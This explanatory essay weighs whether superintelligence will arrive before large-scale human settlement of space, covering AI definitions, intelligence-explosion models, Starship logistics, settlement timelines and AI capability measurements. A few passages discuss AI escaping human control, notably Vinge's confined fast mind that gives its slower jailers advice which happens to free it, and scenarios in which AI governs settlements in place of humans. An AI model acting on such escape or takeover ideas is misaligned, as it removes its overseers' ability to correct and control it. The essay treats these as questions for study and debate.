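# Will superintelligence arrive before humans settle space on a large scale?

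## The question and its terms

Space settlement means people living permanently beyond Earth, in places where they work, raise children and govern themselves. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Neither exists yet, and the question is whether superintelligence will arrive before at least a million people have settled in space. People often imagine a future in which humans plan, build and govern towns across the solar system. That can happen only if settlement grows large before superintelligence exists, or if humans stay in charge afterwards.

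Science fiction writers ran into the difficulty early. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes novelists whose most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not imagine. Vinge wrote that galactic empires had once seemed to belong to whatever came after humans, and that now, "sadly, even interplanetary ones" did.

The order matters because early decisions about settlement might last a very long time. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this could happen. Settlements might spread gradually over a century or longer, and their founding documents could shape them much as the United States constitution has shaped a country whose population grew more than a hundredfold under it. Or expansion might happen quickly, through self-replicating probes (uncrewed spacecraft that build copies of themselves from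 material they find at their destination). The guide quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who thinks that whoever runs such an expansion might fix who governs the settlements, and by what values, for billions of years. 80,000 Hours calls this case very speculative and acknowledges that later events, including the arrival of powerful AI, could cancel the effects of anything people decide now. For example, a constitution that humans write for Mars would matter less if humans no longer made the decisions twenty years later.

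### From outpost to large-scale expansion

An outpost is a crewed base that depends on regular deliveries from Earth, as an Antarctic station depends on ships and aircraft. The International Space Station is an outpost, and the Moon bases that the United States and China have proposed would be too. A first base on Mars would also be an outpost, since it would need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people.

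A self-sustaining settlement is one that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin has outlined a plan for reaching that point on Mars, which extends to giving the planet a breathable atmosphere. 80,000 Hours treats self-sufficiency as the critical step, because that is roughly when a settlement could help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth.

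Large-scale expansion means settlement beyond Earth by about a million people or more, able to survive and grow without supplies from Earth. An example would be a dozen cities on Mars with a million inhabitants in total, which make their own reactors, medicines and computer chips and found new towns as their population grows. Size and independence are both necessary, so a million people on Mars who imported all their chips would not qualify, nor would a self-sufficient village of three thousand.

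### Machine intelligence beyond the human

The standard definition of a machine that outthinks everyone comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

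Good was hopeful about the machine. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, and he expected it to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century. No one did, which is a reason to treat confident dates with some care.

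Vinge accepted that machine intelligence could run away, but rejected the hope that humans could keep it under control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also did not think confinement would work. A person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly could surely, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with helpful advice for them that happened to set the prisoner free. He called that sort of mind, human in quality but much faster, "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, even run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

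Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before him, though apparently for the acceleration of technology in general. Vinge's Singularity required a superhuman mind, but not necessarily an AI. Such a mind might also emerge from computer networks, from people merging with their computers, or from biologists improving the brain. In this respect, his Singularity is broader than superintelligence as defined above, which covers only AI systems.

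The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the word "superintelligence". In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he defined it as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". His book of the same title followed five years later, and Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, paraphrased its definition a little more loosely as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. Both definitions require breadth. A program that beats every mathematician at proofs and every hacker at breaking into networks is not superintelligent if it cannot also plan, persuade and run an organisation better than people can. The distinction matters in practice because AI systems could become superhuman at mathematics or cyberattacks long before they do so generally, as Chan, Winter and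 colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the stage below superintelligence: an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. Forecasters define AGI in different ways, so a forecast means little without its definition. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that nobody was in a position to know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades or several centuries, but he expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker. The length of that step matters for settlement. If superintelligence came eighty years after AGI, people could spend that time directing AGI engineers on Mars, but a gap of two years would be too short to do much.

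An intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems improve AI research, could make the gap short. Chan and colleagues use the term only for an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

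People often confuse the intelligence explosion with a singularity in the mathematical sense, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. In the classic example, from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI feedback, notes that the population is still finite a month before that date.

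Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a curve of this kind requires demanding conditions. The usual model is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of an AI system, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a singularity. Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although not in this model. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

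The algebra depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each one after it takes half as long as the last. Twelve plus six plus three and so on never exceeds twenty-four, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If every generation takes six months, capability would not become infinite by any date, however large each improvement may be. Real generations cannot shrink to nothing, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The argument about settlement only requires capability to surpass that of the best humans, which can happen even if growth later slows.

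AGI and superintelligence are kinds of system, while an intelligence explosion is a period of history. An explosion might end before it produces superintelligence, and superintelligence might come from decades of steady work without an explosion. Vinge's singularity is the point after which minds greater than human make the future unpredictable to us. Of these, superintelligence is the only one whose date matters to the question, however it is developed.

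### What "human-run" means

A settlement is human-run if humans make the decisions that shape it and could change those decisions, whoever or whatever does the physical work. Three imaginary settlements illustrate the limits of this definition.

Suppose robots dig the tunnels and assemble the reactors of a Martian city, while an elected council of humans decides where the city grows, who may move in and what it taxes. The city is human-run as long as the council can change course. Even if machines draft every plan and the councillors approve plans they cannot understand, they still govern if they could refuse a plan and get a different one that they asked for. They no longer govern if refusing would cut off the air because no human understands the life-support system any more. Chan and colleagues warn that something similar could happen inside AI companies, where people who take less part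 in the research could lose both the chance and the expertise to find and fix mistakes.

In another city, all the residents are human, but an AI makes every decision, including who gets to decide. This city is not human-run, even though the AI may decide very well and a million people could live there contentedly. Vinge imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its master's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over, in a universe "filled with benevolent gods". The city would count as human-run if the residents had chosen to delegate and could take the decisions back next year, because they would still control who decides.

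Digital copies of human minds are the hardest case. In whole brain emulation, as Bostrom describes it, technicians would scan a brain in thin slices, software would assemble a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, and a powerful computer would run the result. 80,000 Hours suggests that fast probes might carry minds in some such form to places biological humans could not reach. If the copies think as the originals did and govern the planet they settle, it is reasonable to call the settlement human-run, at least in a stretched sense. Anyone who thinks a copy of a person is not a person will disagree. A copy running a million times faster than a brain would also be weakly superhuman on Vinge's account, so it is unclear how long "human" would be the right word for it. Bostrom lists uploading among the technologies that superintelligence could develop quickly, and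 he also counts brain emulation as one route to machine intelligence. A planet of copies therefore probably belongs to a world where superintelligence already exists or is close, so this case gives little reason to hope that settlement will come first.

### Which comes first, and who is in charge

Whether superintelligence or large-scale space settlement comes first does not determine who governs afterward. Good (1962), writing about machines that would serve as oracles, thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If that had worked, superintelligence would have come first and humans would still have governed. Humans could also settle space first and then hand their affairs to AI systems well short of superintelligence.

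| | Humans run the expansion | AI runs the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale expansion comes first** | A million people on Mars govern their own cities; superintelligence arrives later or never | Settlers leave every decision to AI systems that are useful but not superintelligent |
| **Superintelligence comes first** | Human institutions direct a superintelligent adviser, as in Good's proposal for the United Nations | Machines plan and govern the settlements, with or without human residents, as Vinge expected |

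Even in the upper left cell, humans could govern Mars for fifty years and then lose control of it to AI when superintelligence arrived on Earth. An early start would still give them a period of human government and whatever institutions they built during it. The outcome in the lower left cell depends on preparation. The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) cites one human advantage, that "we get to make the first move", and the book examines whether people can set the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion is survivable.

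### The argument in five premises

The case against a human-run expansion goes as follows.

1. Large-scale settlement takes decades.
2. Superintelligence is likely to arrive sooner than that, unless AI stalls.
3. Only a long, worldwide stall would reverse the order.
4. Such a stall is unlikely.
5. Once superintelligence exists, humans would probably not run the expansion by default.

It follows that humans will probably not plan, build and govern the settlement of the solar system on a large scale. The first two premises are linked. 80,000 Hours thinks one might reasonably expect transformative AI before wide settlement, because settling widely looks very difficult without the sophisticated engineering automation that such AI would bring. If so, the obvious way to speed up settlement is to build transformative AI first.

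Some of the evidence for the second premise comes from AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

In the third and fourth premises, a stall is a worldwide near-halt in the growth of AI capability that lasts decades. A slowdown is continued progress at a lower rate, which delays superintelligence without preventing it. In the stall Vinge imagined, hardware would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember a golden age and also an end of progress. He did not expect this to happen, but he returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk that he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

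The first four premises concern whether superintelligence or large-scale settlement comes first, and the fifth concerns who has control once superintelligence exists. A person can be confident about the order but much less sure about who will control the expansion. For illustration, someone who puts the chance of superintelligence coming first at 90 per cent, and the chance of AI then running the expansion at 70 per cent, would put the chance of both at 63 per cent. The following sections test each premise in turn, starting with how long settlement would take.

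## How long it would take people to settle space on a large scale

About ten people live away from Earth at any one time, usually seven on the International Space Station and three on the Chinese station Tiangong. All orbit within a few hundred kilometres of the ground and depend on supplies brought by cargo ships. Large-scale settlement would require that population to grow a hundred-thousandfold and no longer depend on those supplies.

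### Where human spaceflight stands

People last walked on the Moon in December 1972, and nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for the next fifty-three years. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon without landing (Dodson, 2026, *NASA to Discuss Artemis Acceleration, Status of Upcoming Moon Missions*). Their mission, Artemis II, was the first crewed flight of the NASA programme that aims to land people there again.

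Money and politics explain the gap better than engineering does. NASA cancelled three further Apollo landings, mostly to save money, and its share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to less than half of 1 per cent today. The United States could reach the Moon but chose not to go for half a century. A forecast of settlement based only on what rockets will be able to do leaves out such choices.

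NASA now plans to land astronauts on the Moon with Artemis IV, as soon as 2028. In 2027, the crew of Artemis III will practise docking in Earth orbit with the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. In September, Sauers (2026) reported in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* that Artemis III was about three months late and that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, called a launch in summer 2027 the best case. NASA has also shelved a planned station in lunar orbit in favour of a base on the surface.

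Plans for Mars depend mostly on Starship, a rocket SpaceX has been testing at full scale since 2023. It has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, also called Starship, which carries the cargo or crew. SpaceX plans to reuse both. The upper stage first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on the fourteenth flight. It stayed up for about two hours instead of the planned ten, according to Engadget's *SpaceX’s first attempt to catch both Starship stages takes place November 13* (2026).

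Flight 15 went better. It lifted off from Texas on 13 November, released 26 satellites and circled the Earth fourteen times. The next day, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the upper stage as it came down, which SpaceX had never attempted. The booster's engines stopped too early on its return, and it diverted into the Gulf of Mexico (SpacePolicyOnline, *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, 2026).

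After catching a ship, SpaceX still has to inspect the heat shield and engines to find out whether it is fit to fly again (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). SpaceX has reflown boosters twice, but it has yet to show a quick turnaround with either stage (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

### Why a ship to Mars has to refuel

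Starship uses up most of its propellant in reaching orbit. To go on to Mars it must gain roughly another 4 kilometres per second, and the rocket equation gives the price:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / v)

Here m₀ is the ship's mass before the burn, m₁ is its mass afterwards, Δv is the speed it gains and v is the speed of its exhaust. For Starship's engines in a vacuum, v is about 3.7 kilometres per second. The ratio comes to about 2.9. If the ship, its cargo and the fuel for landing together weigh 250 tonnes, the ship needs nearly 490 tonnes of propellant to leave Earth orbit. A tanker that delivered 100 tonnes at a time would have to make five trips.

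SpaceX has worked out the launch sequence for the Moon, and a flight to Mars would follow the same pattern. Tankers launch one after another and fill a depot in orbit. The ship bound for the Moon or Mars then launches, docks with the depot, fills its tanks and fires its engines.

Nobody has transferred propellant in orbit on anything like the necessary scale. Spacecraft have passed ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, and Starship has moved several tonnes of liquid oxygen between its own tanks. But Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that no one has docked two giant ships and pumped hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one to the other. Both liquids boil away as sunlight warms the tanks, so a slow series of tanker flights would lose some of the propellant already delivered.

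SpaceX had still not tried ship-to-ship refuelling after Flight 15. The test needs two launches, and the company has missed earlier dates for it, according to *Starship po 15. locie. Co dalej z wielką rakietą SpaceX?* on the Polish site Geekweek. The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit* reports that SpaceX now expects to try it early in 2027 and to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon late that year.

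Even the number of tanker flights is disputed. Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, has suggested that one Moon landing could take as many as 22 launches. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects six or eight. The difference would matter far more for a thousand ships than for a single expedition.

A ship can reach Mars on a reasonable amount of fuel only if it leaves during a few weeks around the right alignment of Earth and Mars, and the trip takes six months or more. Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so the alignment recurs every 1 / (1/365 − 1/687), or about 780 days, which is just under 26 months. After the window at the end of 2026, the next ones open around the turn of 2029, in early 2031 and in spring 2033.

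The wait between launch windows slows learning as well as migration. If a landing fails because of a faulty valve, engineers can fix the valve in a month, but they cannot test the fix on Mars until the next window. At one attempt per window, ten attempts would take about twenty years.

### Musk's dates and their record

Musk has set more dates for Mars than anyone else, and a good many of them have passed.

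| Musk's target | When he set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed Dragon capsule lands on Mars in 2018 | 2016 | SpaceX dropped the project in 2017 |
| People leave for Mars in 2024 | 2017 | No Starship had reached orbit by then |
| Uncrewed Starships leave for Mars in 2026 | 2024 | SpaceX had not tried the refuelling they need |
| A million people live on Mars by 2050 | 2020 | Still open |
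| A city on the Moon within about ten years | 2026 | Still open |
| Self-sustaining cities on Mars in 2045 to 2055 | Current target | Still open |

Between 2016 and 2024, Musk moved his date for the first uncrewed Mars landing from 2018 to 2026, a delay of one year for every year that passed. His date for a large Martian population has hardly moved, so his schedule leaves less and less time to build the city. In a 2016 talk, he estimated that it would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure to reach a million people and a fully self-sustaining civilisation. If the first ship left in 2029, that estimate would give a date between 2069 and 2129, well after the one he gives now.

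Others made similarly optimistic forecasts before Musk. In August 1969 Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of the Moon rocket, presented a plan to put people on Mars in 1982. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1974 that a colony of 10,000 people in orbit might exist by 1988. Both dates depended on governments continuing to spend as they had during the race to the Moon, but governments did not keep up that spending.

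However, Musk has been better at building machines than at predicting when they will be ready. Falcon 9, SpaceX's smaller rocket, flew 165 times in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. Most of those flights used boosters that had flown before, a practice many people in the launch industry had once thought would never be profitable. A missed date is fairly good evidence that a Mars landing will come years later than Musk expects, but weak evidence that SpaceX will never land there.

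In early 2026 SpaceX made the Moon a higher priority than Mars. The trip takes a few days and a ship can leave every ten days or so, so engineers could correct mistakes far faster than on Mars. A lunar city is a plausible way to learn how to settle space, but it would be harder to sustain without Earth than a Martian one, because the Moon has very little of the carbon and nitrogen needed for crops, plastics and breathable air. A lunar base of several thousand people in 2036 would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would probably still be an outpost rather than a large-scale settlement.

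SpaceX has also given Musk a share award that vests only when a million people live on Mars. He will be 84 if the city is ready in 2055. The award probably changes his behaviour little, because he had already set himself that goal, and it doesn't raise the money needed to build the city.

### Moving a million people

Suppose the first ten people land on Mars in 2031 and the population doubles at every departure window, which comes every 26 months. Growing from ten to a million would take 16.6 doublings (log₂ 100,000), or 36 years, so Mars would have a million inhabitants in 2067.

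Doubling every 26 months means growing by 38 per cent a year. The fastest-growing countries on Earth grow by 3 or 4 per cent, so births could supply only a small part of the increase. The rest would have to come by ship, mostly near the end. In the final doubling, close to half a million people would need to travel in a single launch window, which would take 5,000 ships carrying 100 people each.

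Moving a million people to Mars at a steady rate over 20 years, with 100 on each ship, would take 10,000 crewed flights. Those 20 years would include about 9.2 launch windows, so about 1,100 crewed ships would have to leave in each one. In 2020, Musk described a fleet of nearly that size, with a thousand ships carrying 100,000 people per window. But a ship that goes to Mars usually cannot get back in time for the next window, so SpaceX would need around 2,200 ships to send 1,100 each time.

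Each crewed ship also needs tankers. If it needs eight, the upper end of Musk's figure for the Moon, the total is about 4,500 launches a year. If it needs 22, the total is about 11,500. Wall reports that Musk's target for Starship is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour, mainly to launch satellites. That is sixty times as many launches as Falcon 9 made in 2025, and Starship has flown fifteen times in total.

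Cargo could easily outweigh the passengers. Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tonnes from Earth, or one tonne for each of its million inhabitants. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and houses seven people, or 60 tonnes per person, and its crew still depends on food from Earth. If a million settlers each needed that much imported equipment, they would need 60 million tonnes, which would take 600,000 landings by ships carrying 100 tonnes each. Musk's million tonnes would be enough only if the settlers made almost everything heavy from Martian material, and started doing so early.

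Launch prices have already fallen a long way. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center calculated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle had cost about $54,500 for each kilogram it took to low orbit, against $2,700 for Falcon 9. The Space Launch System, the expendable rocket that NASA uses for Artemis, would be too expensive for settlement at the $4 billion a launch it is reputed to cost. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants to rid it of that reputation, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету ради запусков* (2026).

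Starship launches would have to become far cheaper. If each trip takes one crewed ship carrying 100 people and eight tankers, at $100 million a launch, it would cost $9 million per person, or $9 trillion to move a million people. At $10 million a launch, which Musk has said is achievable, the cost would fall to $900,000 per person and $900 billion in total. Spread over twenty years, that is $45 billion a year, nearly twice NASA's whole budget, not counting the cost of the ships or the city. A rich company or a determined government could find that much money, but it would have to be willing to keep spending it for decades.

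### What cheap launches leave unsolved

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that rockets have improved much faster than knowledge of how to keep people alive, healthy and at peace once they arrive. They began writing the book as enthusiasts and became sceptics, though they do not claim that settlement is impossible. They want people to do the missing research first, wait, and then go in large numbers, since a small settlement would be fragile.

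Settlers would first need air, water and food. The space station recovers about 98 per cent of its water, but its food comes from Earth. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, to live for two years on what grew inside. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After sixteen months the oxygen level had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent, and the managers pumped in more oxygen. Unlike the crew, settlers on Mars could not open a door to breathable air if things went badly.

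A later Chinese experiment was more encouraging. In 2017 and 2018, eight volunteers took turns living four at a time in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. They recycled about 98 per cent of the material they used. Small closed systems may be close to workable, but nobody has run a closed system for a thousand people, or for twenty years without spare parts from outside.

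Radiation is easier to measure. The Curiosity rover recorded about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and about 0.64 a day on the surface. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career. A settler who spent six months in flight and then lived on the surface without shielding would pass that limit after about fourteen months there.

Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, thinks people exaggerate the danger of radiation. In *The Case for Mars* (1996), he estimated that a return trip to Mars would raise a traveller's risk of fatal cancer by about one percentage point, which is less than the risk a smoker would avoid by quitting for the trip. He is probably right about expeditions, but settlers who stay for life would need to cover their homes with a couple of metres of soil and spend most of their lives underground. Covering the homes would be laborious but would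 require no new discovery.

Whether people could reproduce in low gravity is more uncertain, because there are almost no data. Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent of Earth's, and on the Moon 17 per cent. No mammal has gone from conception to adulthood in either. Japanese researchers have grown mouse embryos for a few days on the space station. They have also kept adult mice there in a centrifuge at lunar gravity, which prevented muscle wasting, but some muscle fibres still changed type. Neither experiment shows whether a child's bones, heart and balance would develop normally.

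If children cannot grow up healthy on Mars, a colony of a million immigrants would be like a very large research station, and its population would die out once ships stopped bringing new people. Zubrin expects Martian gravity to be enough for children to grow up healthy. O'Neill's followers, among them Jeff Bezos, the founder of Blue Origin, prefer to avoid the problem by building habitats in space that spin to imitate Earth's gravity. Each habitat would need millions of tonnes of metal and shielding, so its builders would first have to set up mines and factories off Earth. Animal experiments could answer the biological question much more cheaply, but raising several generations of mammals in partial gravity would take years, and nobody has started.

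Estimates disagree most about how many people an independent economy needs. In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that it takes between a hundred million and a billion people to keep modern technology going, counting all the specialists behind a jet engine or a microchip and the people who teach them and treat them when they are ill. At the other extreme, Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, calculated in 2020 that 110 people could be enough to survive on another planet.

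Both numbers may be reasonable, because Salotti's settlers live much more simply. But even a simple Martian village needs electronics, because its air depends on pumps, seals, sensors and a power supply. Zubrin proposes that settlers make their own steel, glass, plastics and food, and import small, valuable things such as chips. This is sensible for a young town, but however large the town grows, it would still depend on Earth for the parts it can least do without.

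Automation might shrink the workforce Stross has in mind, and SpaceX expects robots to do much of the early building. But a factory that could make its own chips and replacement parts with few human workers would need AI far better than today's.

Finally, someone has to pay to start a settlement and to keep it going. Stross's 2007 essay *The High Frontier, Redux* repeats a remark by the novelist Bruce Sterling, who said he would believe in settlers on Mars when he saw people settling the Gobi Desert, which is far more hospitable and far cheaper to reach. Antarctica is an even closer comparison. The air there is breathable and people have wintered there since 1899, but only about a thousand people live there through the winter today, almost all of them at government expense.

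Zubrin replies that Mars would export ideas. In *The New World on Mars* (2024), he argues that a shortage of workers would force settlers to invent labour-saving machines, as he believes it did in nineteenth-century America, and that they could sell the patents on Earth. He also hopes that freedom would attract people, as it drew religious dissenters across the Atlantic. The argument about patents is weak, since an inventor who wants to sell a machine on Earth can develop it there without paying for life support. The argument about freedom is stronger, because people have often moved when it made no financial sense. It explains why some people would go to Mars, but not who would build a city for them.

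### Forecasts of a landing and a settlement

Official dates for the first people on Mars mostly fall in the 2030s and early 2040s. In 2021 the head of China's main rocket institute presented a plan for crewed launches in 2033, 2035, 2037 and later. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the United States government, concluded in 2019 that NASA could not send a crew even to orbit Mars by 2033, and that the earliest possible date was 2037 without delays. Starship may be better than the vehicles in that study, but NASA's planned Moon landing is two years away and the agency has neither a tested lander nor a crewed ship for Mars.

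Dated forecasts of a self-sustaining settlement are much rarer. Besides Musk's, the best known is from the government of the United Arab Emirates, which announced in 2017 that it wanted a settlement on Mars by 2117. A government risks little by naming a date a century away, so this forecast deserves about as much weight as Musk's, for the opposite reason. The three dates below are therefore calculated from stated assumptions.

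The early date is about 2055. It assumes that SpaceX masters refuelling in 2027, lands cargo in 2029 and sends the first ten people in 2031, and that the population then nearly triples at each of the next eleven launch windows. It also assumes that children develop normally, closed life support works at the first serious attempt, a million people are enough to make everything they need, and funding never runs short. Each of these might happen, but the date requires all of them, and the programme's schedule has so far slipped by a year every year. Even if all of them happen, settlement is still 29 years away.

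About 2110 is a more reasonable guess. This assumes that the first ten people arrive around 2040, roughly when the more cautious official plans would have them there, and that the population then doubles at every second launch window. At that rate, reaching large-scale settlement takes 72 years. Growth of 17 per cent a year for that long would still be remarkable. This schedule allows for some failed landings, a recession or two and a generation of experiments on reproduction, provided the results are favourable.

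A late estimate can be based on the growth of the British colonies in North America. They had about 350 settlers in 1610 and 1.2 million people in 1750, including enslaved Africans, so their population doubled roughly every twelve years. If Mars had ten people in 2050 and grew at that rate, it would reach a million around 2250. Mars might grow more slowly, because the colonists had air, soil, rivers and timber, and tobacco to sell. A settlement with nothing to sell might stay the size of an Antarctic base indefinitely, and if Stross is right about how many specialists a settlement needs, even a million people would still depend on shipments from Earth.

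## How soon superintelligence could arrive

If large-scale settlement takes until 2055 at the earliest, and more plausibly until about 2110, there is plenty of time for superintelligence to arrive first. Most forecasts put AGI, the stage before superintelligence, between 2027 and 2050. Those forecasts are based partly on measurements of how fast AI systems are improving, and these measurements are fairly reliable for some kinds of work. The forecasts also depend on a much less certain judgement about how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

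### How long a task AI can do

The systems that matter most here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then use tools, write code and run it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where several people succeed at a task it uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve, which uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, can be written like this:

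p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of h if β is 1.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human testers are new to each task, as a new hire would be, and someone who knew the project would be quicker. A system with an eight-hour horizon may therefore not be able to do a professional's job for a day. The 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks, and results vary widely from one task to another. METR first estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5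 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The increase from 110 minutes to 16 hours is slightly more than three doublings in about a year.

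METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with its original set of tasks. To estimate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. The longest tasks in the original set took people about 16 hours. If an agent solves nearly all of them, its horizon might be 20 hours or 60, and the curve would fit almost equally well.

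In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, as its own researchers do, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

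The way developers train models probably explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its answer is right. That works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check automatically whether a research direction was worth choosing, and it may take years to find out.

METR earlier studied other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system that can do two days of programming may manage only a few minutes of another job.

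Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years came from the choice of tasks. The three doublings after o3 were all above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty does rise with task length.

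### Scores across many tests

Time horizons cover only one family of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

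The constant a measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Because Epoch estimates every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) together, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In September 2026 Epoch put the recent rate at about 14, so public models have improved at a fairly steady pace for more than two years. But a point on the index needn't correspond to a fixed amount of intelligence, so if the yearly gain doubles, that doesn't mean AI is becoming intelligent twice as fast.

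Individual benchmarks can go from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in under two years. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle, while leading AI systems scored below 5 per cent. By late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected the best score by the end of the year to be 96.5 per cent. The puzzles have definite answers, as most benchmark questions do, so this progress shows little about the judgement that METR's models lacked.

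### AI that does AI research

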